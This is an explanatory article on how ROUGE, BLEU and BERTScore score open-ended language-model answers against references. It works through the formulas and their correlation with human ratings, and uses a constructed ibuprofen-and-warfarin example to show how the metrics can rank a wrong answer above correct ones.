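# Scoring open-ended AI answers with ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore: what the scores measure and what they miss

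## What does it mean to score an answer against a reference?

ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore are formulas for automatically grading machine-written text. Each compares a machine's text with one that somebody prepared in advance and returns a number for how similar they are. They were designed for translations, summaries and image captions, but researchers and software companies now also use them to score answers from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Those answers often run to a paragraph or more.

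The prepared text is the *reference answer* and the model's text is the *candidate answer*. Developers often call the reference the "ground truth", which Microsoft uses to mean the response a developer would expect from the system. The term is a little misleading because there may be many other good answers.

Most researchers treat human ratings as the standard, but human grading is slow and expensive. A formula can grade thousands of answers in minutes by comparing each one with a reference. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that this approach assumes a text is better the closer it comes to the reference.

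### Tokens, n-grams, precision and recall

To compare two texts, a program first splits them into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An *n-gram* is n consecutive tokens, so a 1-gram is a single token and a 2-gram is two adjacent tokens.

Suppose the reference is "the train leaves at nine" and the candidate is "the train leaves early". Three of the candidate's four words also occur in the reference, so its *precision* is 3/4. *Recall* is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate, here 3/5. Both can also be computed on pairs of words. Two of the candidate's three pairs ("the train" and "train leaves") occur among the reference's four, so precision falls to 2/3 and recall to 2/4. Longer n-grams (sequences of n words) take more account of word order, but *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) points out that they also tie the score more tightly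 to the exact form of the reference.

Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. A candidate consisting of the single word "train" has a precision of 1. A candidate that lists half the dictionary has excellent recall. The usual remedy is *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. For the one-word candidate, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/5, F1 is 0.33, where an ordinary average would give 0.6. For "the train leaves early", counting single words, F1 is 0.67. That candidate leaves out the hour of departure, which is presumably what the person asking wanted to know, but F1 counts every word equally, so omitting "nine" lowers the score exactly as much as omitting "at".

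Comparison with a reference can work fairly well for a *factoid question*, which has a single short, checkable answer. For example, almost every correct answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" contains the word "Canberra". Comparison is less reliable for a *long-form answer*, which responds at length to a question that allows many good answers. Two experts may both answer correctly while choosing different points, ordering them differently and sharing little vocabulary.

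Even with a four-word reference, BLEU can score a wrong answer above a right one. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars" and two candidates, "consumers prefer imported cars" and "people like visiting places abroad". Only the first means the same as the reference, but BLEU scores the second higher. Collecting several references can reduce the problem. The image-captioning data that Zhang and colleagues used had about five captions per picture, and they scored each candidate against every caption and kept the highest score. Five captions probably cover a good part of what one can sensibly say about a photograph in a sentence. Five paragraphs would cover far less of what one can sensibly say about, for example, the causes of inflation, and most datasets supply only one reference.

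### How researchers test a score

A score of 0.4 has no meaning by itself. To find out whether it tracks quality, researchers ask people to rate the same texts, say from 1 to 5, and then calculate how strongly the two sets of numbers agree. The result is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (complete disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement). Three versions are common:

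- Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores and ratings follow a straight line.
- Spearman's coefficient does the same with ranks in place of the raw numbers, so it asks only for a matching order.
- Kendall's coefficient goes through the texts two at a time and compares how often scores and ratings agree on which is better with how often they disagree.

A great deal depends on what the researchers correlate. *Answer-level correlation* uses single answers. *System-level correlation* uses averages: one mean score and one mean rating for each model. (Work on translation usually speaks of "segments", meaning sentences or so, where this text speaks of answers.) The two can come apart completely, as in this invented case with three models and three answers from each:

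| Model | Human ratings of its answers | Scores of the same answers | Mean rating | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Y | 2, 3, 4 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Z | 3, 4, 5 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 4 | 0.50 |

The system-level correlation between mean scores and mean human ratings is 1 on all three coefficients, so someone who only wants to know which model is best can trust this score. Over the nine single answers, however, all three coefficients are 0, and the score doesn't show whether a particular answer is good. Three of the answers score 0.40, but their human ratings are 1, 3 and 5. Each model's worst answer also gets that model's highest score.

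The gap also appears in real data, though it is less extreme. Averaging over many texts cancels out chance differences in wording that can dominate a single comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Czech-to-English translation, BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with human ratings over whole systems and a Kendall correlation of 0.23 over single sentences. These are different coefficients, and the first is based on only five systems, so the difference between them is only a rough indication of the gap. But Oliva and colleagues cite earlier studies in which automatic scores were also better at comparing systems than at judging sentences.

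According to the same review, BLEU and ROUGE's inventors originally validated them only at the system level. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore at both levels.

How well a score correlates with human judgement also depends on the conditions of the measurement. Oliva and colleagues collect examples. One group found that lexical scores could identify poor systems but struggled to separate medium ones from good ones, which is a problem when comparing models that are all fluent. In a study of weather forecasts, most scores agreed better with lay readers than with experts. When researchers replaced the reference summaries of well-known news datasets with new ones by freelance writers, ROUGE-L (a version of ROUGE) agreed better with human ratings of faithfulness to the article. A claim that a score correlates with human judgement is therefore incomplete without the task, the references, the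 raters and the level.

### From translations to chatbot answers

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, on the idea that a good machine translation should resemble a professional human one. Chin-Yew Lin followed in 2004 with ROUGE, for summaries, and tested it on summarisation data from 2001 to 2003. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues introduced BERTScore to give credit for paraphrases that BLEU misses. It compares numbers that a language model assigns to each token, rather than matching exact words. They evaluated it on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems.

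A reference is more informative for translation, summarization and captioning than for an open question, because the input in these tasks limits what a good answer can say. A translation has to convey what the source sentence says, so good translations differ mostly in phrasing. Similarly, the article limits what a summary can contain, and the picture limits what a caption can describe. A question such as "How should I prepare for a job interview?" puts very few limits on the content of a good answer.

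Researchers also adopted these scores for question answering, largely for practical reasons. *Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) attributes their popularity there to easy implementation, reproducible results and long use in benchmarks. Long use leads to further use, because comparing a new model with older ones requires the same score. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) adds that older datasets typically have a single reference per item, which makes an overlap score quick to compute, and calls the result "metric inertia". This inertia also affects the evaluation of newer systems, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model first looks up documents and then answers from them. These systems need checks on whether the answer is faithful to the documents, but Oliva and colleagues find that many evaluations still rely heavily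 on the traditional scores.

The best recent evidence on how common this remains in research also comes from Yang and colleagues. They had language models extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, and narrowed these down to 3,334 on generating open-ended text. About 95% of the 3,334 used some automatic metric. That figure includes metrics of every kind, so it is an upper limit for the three scores here, but the breakdown by task leaves little doubt about their place:

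- In translation papers, 87% reported BLEU.
- In summarisation papers, ROUGE and BERTScore dominated.
- In dialogue papers, the closest category to chatbots, BLEU was still the most frequent automatic metric.
- Question-answering papers relied heavily on exact matches with the reference, a stricter form of the same approach.

The extraction was imperfect. In a sample of 110 papers, the language models agreed with human annotators about 75% of the time on whether a paper used automatic metrics. Most of the errors involved papers that the annotators did not count as text generation. Agreement rose to 92.5% for papers where the models and annotators agreed on whether the paper counted as text generation.

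Newer methods are mostly used alongside the old scores and have not replaced them. An *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to grade answers, appeared in 46% of the 2025 papers, up from under 1% before 2023. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the 2025 papers. Yang and colleagues also checked 50 papers by hand and found that authors stated what quality a metric should measure in only 21 to 36% of the mentions.

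Narrower surveys report similar findings. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) covers 113 studies, of which 74 used ROUGE, 60 BLEU and 20 BERTScore. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) names ROUGE and BLEU as the most common metrics in benchmarks for long-form generation. It also describes both as measures of semantic similarity, or likeness in meaning, which is odd because BERTScore's inventors began by objecting that BLEU compares only surface forms. Nainia and colleagues report that overlap scores are routinely presented as primary results for biomedical, legal and scientific question-answering models, often without rigorous human evaluation.

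The large providers also build the scores into their products. OpenAI offers developers a text-similarity grader that compares a model's output with a reference, using BLEU, any of six ROUGE variants or a handful of alternatives. Microsoft includes BLEU and ROUGE among the built-in evaluators of its Foundry platform, alongside evaluators that use a language model. It is more selective in the combinations of evaluators it suggests. Only the one for translation includes BLEU, and the one for retrieval-augmented answers includes no overlap scores. Still, Microsoft was adding a BLEU evaluator to its .NET libraries as late as August 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). How many developers choose these options, and for what, is unknown.

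The developer sets a pass threshold for the graders, and Microsoft explains that an answer passes if its score reaches that threshold. This uses BLEU and ROUGE to judge single answers, a use their inventors had not validated. For example, with a threshold of 0.45, Model Z's best answer in the table above fails and its two weaker answers pass.

### The ibuprofen example

The same constructed example illustrates all the scores. Its answers did not come from a model, and they are in lower case without punctuation so that the words are easy to count. The drug warfarin slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen, a common painkiller, can itself cause bleeding.

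**Question:** "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?"

**Reference (14 words):** "you should not take ibuprofen with warfarin because it raises the risk of bleeding"

- **Answer A (13 words):** "you should take ibuprofen with warfarin because it lowers the risk of bleeding"
- **Answer B (12 words):** "avoid the combination since both drugs together make serious bleeding more likely"
- **Answer C (60 words):** the reference sentence, followed by 46 more words: "paracetamol is usually a safer choice for pain or fever but ask a pharmacist first because regular use can also affect warfarin and if you have already taken ibuprofen call your doctor and watch for black stools or unusual bruising or bleeding that does not stop"
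- **Answer D (14 words):** "you should ask the person who prescribed it whether to take ibuprofen with warfarin"

Answer A is dangerously wrong. It copies the reference word for word, except that it drops "not" and changes "raises" to "lowers". Answer B gives the same advice as the reference, for the same reason, in different words. Answer C also gives that advice and adds what to take instead and which warning signs to look for. Answer D is harmless and perhaps prudent, but it doesn't answer the question. Sensible human graders would rank B and C highest, then D, then A, though they would probably disagree somewhat about whether C's extra detail is welcome.

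## What do ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 count?

All three scores count words that the candidate shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-L counts words that come in the same order in both texts, and BLEU-4 counts unbroken runs of one to four words. The formulas take only these two texts as input, so a program can score the ibuprofen answers without the question or any facts about the drug.

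### ROUGE-1

ROUGE stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", and the original definition was indeed a form of recall. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defined ROUGE-N as follows, where N is the length of the n-grams:

ROUGE-N = Σ Count_match(n-gram) / Σ Count(n-gram)

Both sums run over the n-grams of the reference. Count is the number of times an n-gram occurs in the reference, and Count_match is how many of those occurrences match an occurrence in the candidate. A word that occurs once in the reference can match only once, however often the candidate repeats it. The formula gives ROUGE-1 when N = 1 and ROUGE-2 when N = 2, where the n-grams are pairs of adjacent words.

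If there are several references, Lin compares the candidate with each one and keeps the best score. Lin's software also leaves out one reference at a time and averages the results. This allows a human summary to be scored against the remaining references and compared fairly with machine summaries.

Lin illustrates the scores with the reference "police killed the gunman" and three candidates. All the sentences have four words, so recall, precision and F1 are the same here:

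| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| the gunman police killed | 4/4 | 2/3 | 2/4 |

"The gunman kill police" reverses who killed whom, but it has the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores as "police kill the gunman". The scrambled third candidate has a perfect ROUGE-1 because word order doesn't affect that score. "Kill" and "killed" count as different words unless the program first reduces words to their stems, which is optional.

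### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L accounts for word order by using the *longest common subsequence* of two texts. A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting some words and keeping the rest in order. The longest subsequence shared by "police killed the gunman" and "police kill the gunman" is "police the gunman", which has three words. The gap between "police" and "the" does not itself lower the score.

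A program can find the length of this subsequence with a grid that has a row for each reference word and a column for each candidate word. It fills in the grid from the top left:

1. If the row's word and the column's word are the same, the cell gets the value diagonally above and to the left, plus one.
2. If they differ, the cell gets the larger of the values directly above and directly to the left.
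3. The bottom-right cell then holds the length of the longest common subsequence, or LCS.

For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words, Lin defines:

- recall R = LCS / m
- precision P = LCS / n
- ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The number β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. With β = 1, the formula is the ordinary F1. For the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarisation contests, Lin set β so high that only recall counted. So although the paper defines ROUGE-L as an F-measure, in its original use it was a recall score too, and Lin described it that way in his slides from the 2004 workshop.

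Every word in the common subsequence is also a shared word, so for two single sentences ROUGE-L can't be higher than the matching version of ROUGE-1. It is often lower, because only one subsequence counts. In "the gunman police killed", ROUGE-L can count "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both. ROUGE-L also treats consecutive matches the same as matches separated by other words. Lin shows this with the reference A B C D E F G. The candidates A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D each contain A, B, C and D in order, so both score 4/7. ROUGE-W, a weighted variant that Lin proposed, gives them 0.571 and 0.286, but it never became as common as ROUGE-L.

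#### Sentence-level and summary-level ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L has two versions, which can give very different scores for texts of several sentences. Sentence-level ROUGE-L compares the two texts as single sequences of words. Summary-level ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence between each reference sentence and every candidate sentence, then counts the reference words that appear in at least one of these subsequences.

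In Lin's example, the reference sentence is w1 w2 w3 w4 w5, and the candidate has two sentences, w1 w2 w6 w7 w8 and w1 w3 w8 w9 w5. The first candidate sentence matches w1 and w2 in the reference, and the second matches w1, w3 and w5. Together they match four of the five reference words, so recall is 4/5.

The difference matters when an answer gives the same points in another order. For example, a candidate might state the reason before the advice: "it raises the risk of bleeding. you should not take ibuprofen with warfarin". As one sequence of words, its longest common subsequence with the ibuprofen reference is the seven-word advice, and ROUGE-L F1 is 14/27, or 0.519. If the program compares sentence by sentence, both sentences count, and the score is 26/27, or 0.963.

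In Google Research's software package *rouge-score 0.1.2*, the two versions of ROUGE-L are called "rougeL", which ignores line breaks, and "rougeLsum", which treats them as sentence boundaries. Some papers report both, including *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses them on open-ended answers. If a paper reports only "ROUGE-L", readers may not know which version was used. The choice doesn't affect the scores of the four ibuprofen answers, because each is a single line without punctuation.

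#### Lin's tests

Lin tested 17 versions of ROUGE on the DUC data. Human judges had estimated how much of a human summary's content each machine summary covered, and Lin correlated each system's average ROUGE score with its average coverage rating. For 100-word summaries of single news documents in 2002, the Pearson correlations were 0.95 or higher for every version. For 100-word summaries of several documents, ROUGE-L's correlations were 0.49 to 0.65.

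In the 2001 multi-document task, with one reference per summary, ROUGE-1's correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.86 when Lin removed very common words such as "the" and "of". The task had only 14 systems, so that figure is uncertain, but it suggests that matches on common words can add a lot of noise. Removing common words usually helped in Lin's experiments.

The judges rated how much of a reference summary was covered, which is close to what recall measures. They did not check whether answers to questions were true.

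### BLEU-4

BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") measures how much of the candidate occurs in the reference, so it is a precision score. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues built it in three steps in *BLEU* (2002).

Repeating a word that is likely to appear in the references can inflate ordinary precision. BLEU therefore uses clipped precision, which limits the matches for each word to the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven words of the candidate occur in a reference, so ordinary precision is 7/7. "The" occurs at most twice in a single reference, so clipped precision is 2/7. BLEU does the same for runs of two, three and four words, which gives four precisions, p1 to p4.

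BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Papineni and colleagues noticed that precision falls roughly exponentially as the runs of words get longer, so single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average. They tried both averages, and the geometric mean agreed slightly better with human ratings. They stopped at runs of four words because that length gave the best correlation with their English-speaking judges, although three and five did about as well.

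**Brevity penalty.** Precision alone favours very short texts. Papineni and colleagues rejected the usual remedy of adding recall, because BLEU allows several references. Given the references "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more of their words than "I always do", and it is clearly the worse translation. So they multiplied the score by a penalty for shortness:

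- BP = 1 if c > r
- BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest in length if there are several. The complete formula is:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty leaves a candidate four-fifths as long as the reference with 78% of its score, and one half as long with 37%. In Papineni and colleagues' example, the two-word candidate "of the" is compared with references of at least 16 words, so it would keep less than a thousandth of its score. BLEU has no separate penalty for candidates longer than the reference, because every extra unmatched word already lowers precision.

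Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, call the brevity penalty a stop-gap for BLEU's lack of recall. That seems fair, because the penalty depends only on the number of words, so adding any words at all to a short candidate can remove it.

#### What counts as a high BLEU score?

BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but even excellent translations usually score well below 1. A human translator's versions of about 500 sentences from news stories scored 0.3468 against four references, and the same translations scored 0.2571 against two, because more references provide more n-grams to match.

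BLEU scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of references, and no general threshold separates good texts from bad ones. Most datasets for long-form answers have only one reference, which makes BLEU stricter than it would be with several.

### Why a single answer often scores zero

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. They divided the total number of clipped matches across all sentences by the total number of n-grams in the candidates. The brevity penalty also uses total lengths.

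The original BLEU paper explains in a footnote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only when averaged over a test corpus, and that scores for individual sentences will often differ from it. For example, if a system writes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia", the longer n-grams don't match, even though nothing is wrong with the translation. According to the paper, these mismatches should cancel out between systems over many sentences, particularly if translators with different styles wrote the references.

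The evidence for BLEU also came from averages. The BLEU paper compared three commercial translation programs and two human translators on Chinese news. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated 250 translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. With only five data points, two of them humans well ahead of the machines, a high correlation is easier to get than it sounds. BLEU did also rank two very similar programs correctly.

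The geometric mean causes a more drastic problem on a single answer, because BLEU is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. An answer can share most of its words and several three-word phrases with the reference and still score 0 because no run of four words matches. This is common for single sentences, though Papineni and colleagues considered it extremely rare in a test corpus of reasonable size.

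*Smoothing* avoids the zeros by adjusting the counts. In *ORANGE*, Lin and Och (2004) added 1 to both the matches and the total for runs of two or more words. They left single-word counts unchanged, so a candidate that shares no words with the reference still scores zero. Another method, from the official evaluation program of NIST, the US standards institute, replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on.

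Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, tested seven methods on translations from the annual WMT contests. They checked how often BLEU gave the higher score to whichever of two translations human judges preferred. For translation into English, Kendall's coefficient was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. Given how they counted ties, BLEU's ranking matched the judges' on about 58% of pairs without smoothing and at most 62% with it, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Smoothing is worth using, but it only fixes a problem in the calculation, and BLEU was still a poor guide to which of two translations was better.

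### Scoring the ibuprofen answers

The reference is "you should not take ibuprofen with warfarin because it raises the risk of bleeding". ROUGE F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts. Answer A has 13 words and shares 12 of them with the 14-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 12 / (13 + 14) = 24/27.

| Answer | Length | Shared words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L F1 |
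|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong and dangerous) | 13 | 12 | 24/27 = 0.889 | 12 | 0.889 |
| B (correct paraphrase) | 12 | 2 | 4/26 = 0.154 | 2 | 0.154 |
| C (correct, with more detail) | 60 | 14 | 28/74 = 0.378 | 14 | 0.378 |
| D (doesn't answer) | 14 | 8 | 8/14 = 0.571 | 6 | 6/14 = 0.429 |

B shares only "the" and "bleeding" with the reference. D shares eight words, including "the" and "it", but these two come before "take ibuprofen with warfarin" in D and after that phrase in the reference. The longest common subsequence therefore excludes them, so D's ROUGE-L is lower than its ROUGE-1.

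Twenty of C's 60 words occur in the reference, but clipping excludes six repeats, such as the second "warfarin", so only 14 count.

For BLEU-4, the program counts the matches at each length:

| Answer | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Brevity penalty | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/13 | 9/12 | 6/11 | 4/10 | 0.926 | 0.577 |
| B | 2/12 | 0/11 | 0/10 | 0/9 | 0.846 | 0 |
| C | 14/60 | 13/59 | 12/58 | 11/57 | 1 | 0.213 |
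| D | 8/14 | 4/13 | 2/12 | 1/11 | 1 | 0.227 |

All three scores rank the wrong answer (A) first and the answer that avoids the question (D) second. The two correct answers come last, with C third and the paraphrase (B) fourth.

Smoothing raises B's BLEU-4 from 0 to 0.090 with Lin and Och's method and to 0.034 with NIST's. With Lin and Och's method, A, D and C score 0.610, 0.298 and 0.223, so the order doesn't change and B stays last. B's score depends heavily on which method the developer uses, because almost all of it comes from matches that the smoothing added.

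Pooling the four answers into a tiny corpus hides the problem. Together they have 16 matching four-word runs out of 87, and their joint BLEU-4 is 0.252. B's missing matches lower the fractions a little, but none of the fractions is zero. The brevity penalty also disappears, because C's 60 words make up for the shortness of A and B.

Constructed answers prove little alone, but *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) reports a real benchmark question with the same pattern.

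The question there is when a user named Caroline went to a support group, and the reference is "7 May 2023". A correct full sentence, "Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023.", gets a word-overlap F1 of 0.375 and a BLEU-1 (BLEU with single words only) of 0.23. The wrong answer "8 May 2023" gets 0.667 on both. The full sentence scores lower because only three of its 13 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop, match the reference.

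The paper's remedy is to shorten every system's answers before scoring them. When the correct answer is cut to "May 7, 2023", its F1 rises to 0.857, higher than the wrong answer's. Shortening also changed how whole systems compared. Two of the memory systems, Zep and MemoryOS, had almost identical F1 scores before it (35.9 and 35.7 out of 100) and were 5.5 points apart afterwards. Shortening works for dates and names, but there is no obvious way to cut a long explanation down to its reference.

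### Recall or F1?

The ranking of the ibuprofen answers also depends on the choice of F1. With recall alone, as in Lin's original ROUGE-N, the ROUGE-1 scores are:

- C: 14/14 = 1
- A: 12/14 = 0.857
- D: 8/14 = 0.571
- B: 2/14 = 0.143

C moves from third place to first because its 46 extra words don't lower recall. A still ranks above D and B, so recall solves only the problem of the long answer.

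In the general formula, a larger β gives recall more weight. C scores higher than D once β exceeds about 1.8, but it scores higher than A only when β exceeds about 4.4. Few people who report "ROUGE-1" have a particular view on how much more recall should matter than precision, yet that choice determines whether the best or the worst of these answers gets the top score.

Recall made sense in the contests where ROUGE began because they fixed the length of summaries, so a system couldn't raise its recall by writing more. *Selective Encoding for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2017) still used recall for the DUC 2004 data, where summaries had a 75-byte limit, and F1 for a news dataset without a limit. According to *SummaRuNNer* (2016), earlier researchers preferred F1 because neural summarisers can learn when to stop writing, so a score should take the length of their output into account.

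Most papers now report F1. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* uses it for all its ROUGE scores, to balance faithfulness to the reference against coverage of its content. A chatbot's answers have no fixed length, so if only recall were measured, it could easily raise its score by writing more. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) also warns that recall-based ROUGE might not penalise a summary for being too long.

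But F1 penalizes every word that isn't in the reference, including the warning signs in Answer C. Neither version distinguishes useful detail from padding, because both are missing from the reference.

### What changes a score and what doesn't

Small edits to the reference sentence make the formulas' blind spots easier to see. Each candidate below is the reference with one word changed or missing:

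| Edit | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out "not" | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.815 |
| Leave out "the" | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.788 |
| Change "raises" to "increases" | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.783 |
| Change "raises" to "lowers" | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.783 |

Leaving out "not" reverses the advice, but it lowers BLEU-4 less than any other edit. This is because "not" is the third word of the sentence, and words near the edge appear in fewer four-word runs than words further in. Replacing a word with its opposite lowers the score exactly as much as replacing it with a synonym, because neither matches the word in the reference.

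Callison-Burch and colleagues make the same criticisms of BLEU in translation. A synonym counts only if one of the references uses it, and replacing words that match nothing with other words that match nothing doesn't change the score.

BLEU controls word order only loosely. A program can cut a candidate between any two neighbouring words that don't appear consecutively in the reference, then rearrange the pieces without losing any matches. For one 18-word translation, this gives at least 40,320 arrangements that score the same or higher.

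Answer A has four such pieces. One arrangement of them is "the risk of bleeding lowers take ibuprofen with warfarin because it you should". This is nonsense, but its BLEU-4 and ROUGE-1 are still 0.577 and 0.889. Its ROUGE-L falls by half to 0.444, which is higher than the ROUGE-L of Answers B, C and D.

The table summarises how the three scores respond to differences between a candidate and a single reference, using F1 for ROUGE and sentence-level ROUGE-L:

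| Difference | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A synonym in place of a reference word | Falls, as for any wrong word | Falls, as for any wrong word | Falls, as for any wrong word |
| A missing "not" | Falls, as for any missing word | Falls, as for any missing word | Falls by an amount that depends on position |
| The same words in another order | No change | Usually falls | Falls if shared runs break up |
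| The same matches with other words between them, at equal length | No change | No change | Falls |
| Extra detail, true or false, in words the reference lacks | Falls | Falls | Usually falls |
| Fewer words than the reference | Recall falls | Recall falls | Brevity penalty applies |
| No run of four words in common | No direct effect | No direct effect | Zero without smoothing |
| Whether the answer is true or addresses the question | Not an input | Not an input | Not an input |

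## What does BERTScore compute?

Unlike ROUGE and BLEU, BERTScore gives partial credit for words that aren't in the reference but resemble words that are. It uses a language model to estimate how similar two words are, such as "increases" and "raises" or "lowers" and "raises", then averages these similarities over the whole text.

### Contextual embeddings and cosine similarity

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a token. Older methods gave each word one fixed list. A *contextual embedding* also depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan".

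The numbers come from a language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which the score is named after. BERT and similar models are much smaller than the models behind chatbots, and they turn text into numbers rather than write answers. During training, the model learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words that remain.

An embedding can be pictured as an arrow. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two arrows, a and b:

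cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Opposite directions don't correspond to opposite meanings, so "rises" and "falls" can have a high positive cosine.

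### The algorithm

Zhang and colleagues compute the score as follows:

1. Split both texts into tokens, using the language model's own rules. Unusual words become several tokens.
2. Run each text through the model separately to get an embedding for every token.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every reference token and every candidate token.
4. For each reference token, keep the highest cosine. The average of these is recall.
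5. For each candidate token, keep the highest cosine. The average of these is precision.
6. Combine the two into F1.

If the reference has k tokens with embeddings x₁ to x_k, and the candidate has l tokens with embeddings y₁ to y_l, the formulas are:

- R = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- P = (1/l) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- F1 = the harmonic mean of P and R, as before

BERTScore uses *greedy* matching, which pairs each token with its best counterpart even if that counterpart is already matched to another token. One candidate word can therefore match several reference words, and BERTScore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping. MoverScore, a similar method from the same year, computes the best overall assignment instead. When Zhang and colleagues tried that approach on translations, it didn't consistently improve agreement with human ratings.

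The formulas also don't use a token's position in the text. Word order affects the score only through the embeddings, which change somewhat when a word's neighbours change.

Length has a more direct effect. As with ROUGE, a longer answer tends to have higher recall and lower precision.

### A worked example

Take the reference "bleeding risk rises" and two candidates: "bleeding risk falls", which is wrong, and "haemorrhage gets likelier", which is right. The cosines in this table are invented:

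| Reference token | bleeding | risk | falls | haemorrhage | gets | likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bleeding | **0.96** | 0.55 | 0.45 | **0.80** | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| risk | 0.55 | **0.95** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | **0.70** |
| rises | 0.45 | 0.50 | **0.85** | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.55 |

The first three columns of numbers belong to the wrong candidate and the last three to the correct one. Bold marks the best matches, which here are the same in both directions, so precision, recall and F1 are equal:

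- "bleeding risk falls": (0.96 + 0.95 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.92
- "haemorrhage gets likelier": (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70

The two occurrences of "bleeding" have a cosine of 0.96 rather than 1 because their contexts differ. BERTScore gives the paraphrase a higher score than ROUGE or BLEU, which would both give it 0, but the wrong statement still scores much higher than the paraphrase.

Averaging also limits how much a single word can affect the score. Answer A in the ibuprofen example lacks the reference's "not". Suppose the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.60, and a copy of the word would have scored 0.95. Averaged over the reference's 14 tokens, that difference of 0.35 lowers recall by 0.025. In a 200-token reference, the same omission would lower recall by less than 0.002. The real effect could be larger, because leaving out "not" may also shift the embeddings of the words around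 it. Finding the answers' actual BERTScores would require running the model.

#### Giving rare words more weight

An optional refinement gives more weight to rare words, which often carry more of the content. The weight is the *inverse document frequency*, or idf:

idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w)

Recall then becomes a weighted average:

R = Σᵢ idf(xᵢ) × maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) / Σᵢ idf(xᵢ)

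Suppose a test set has 1,000 references, of which 100 contain "bleeding", 100 contain "risk" and 10 contain "rises". With natural logarithms, the weights are 2.3, 2.3 and 4.6, so "rises" counts twice as much as either of the others. Recall for the wrong candidate drops from 0.92 to 0.90. But recall for the paraphrase drops too, from 0.70 to 0.675, because "rises" is the word it matches worst.

Idf weighting can make BERTScore penalize a missing "not" even less, because "not" is a common word and gets a low weight. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting clearly helped with captions, but with translations it sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all. They left it out of most of their experiments. The documentation for their code package warns that the weights become unreliable when there are few references.

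### Why do opposites get similar embeddings?

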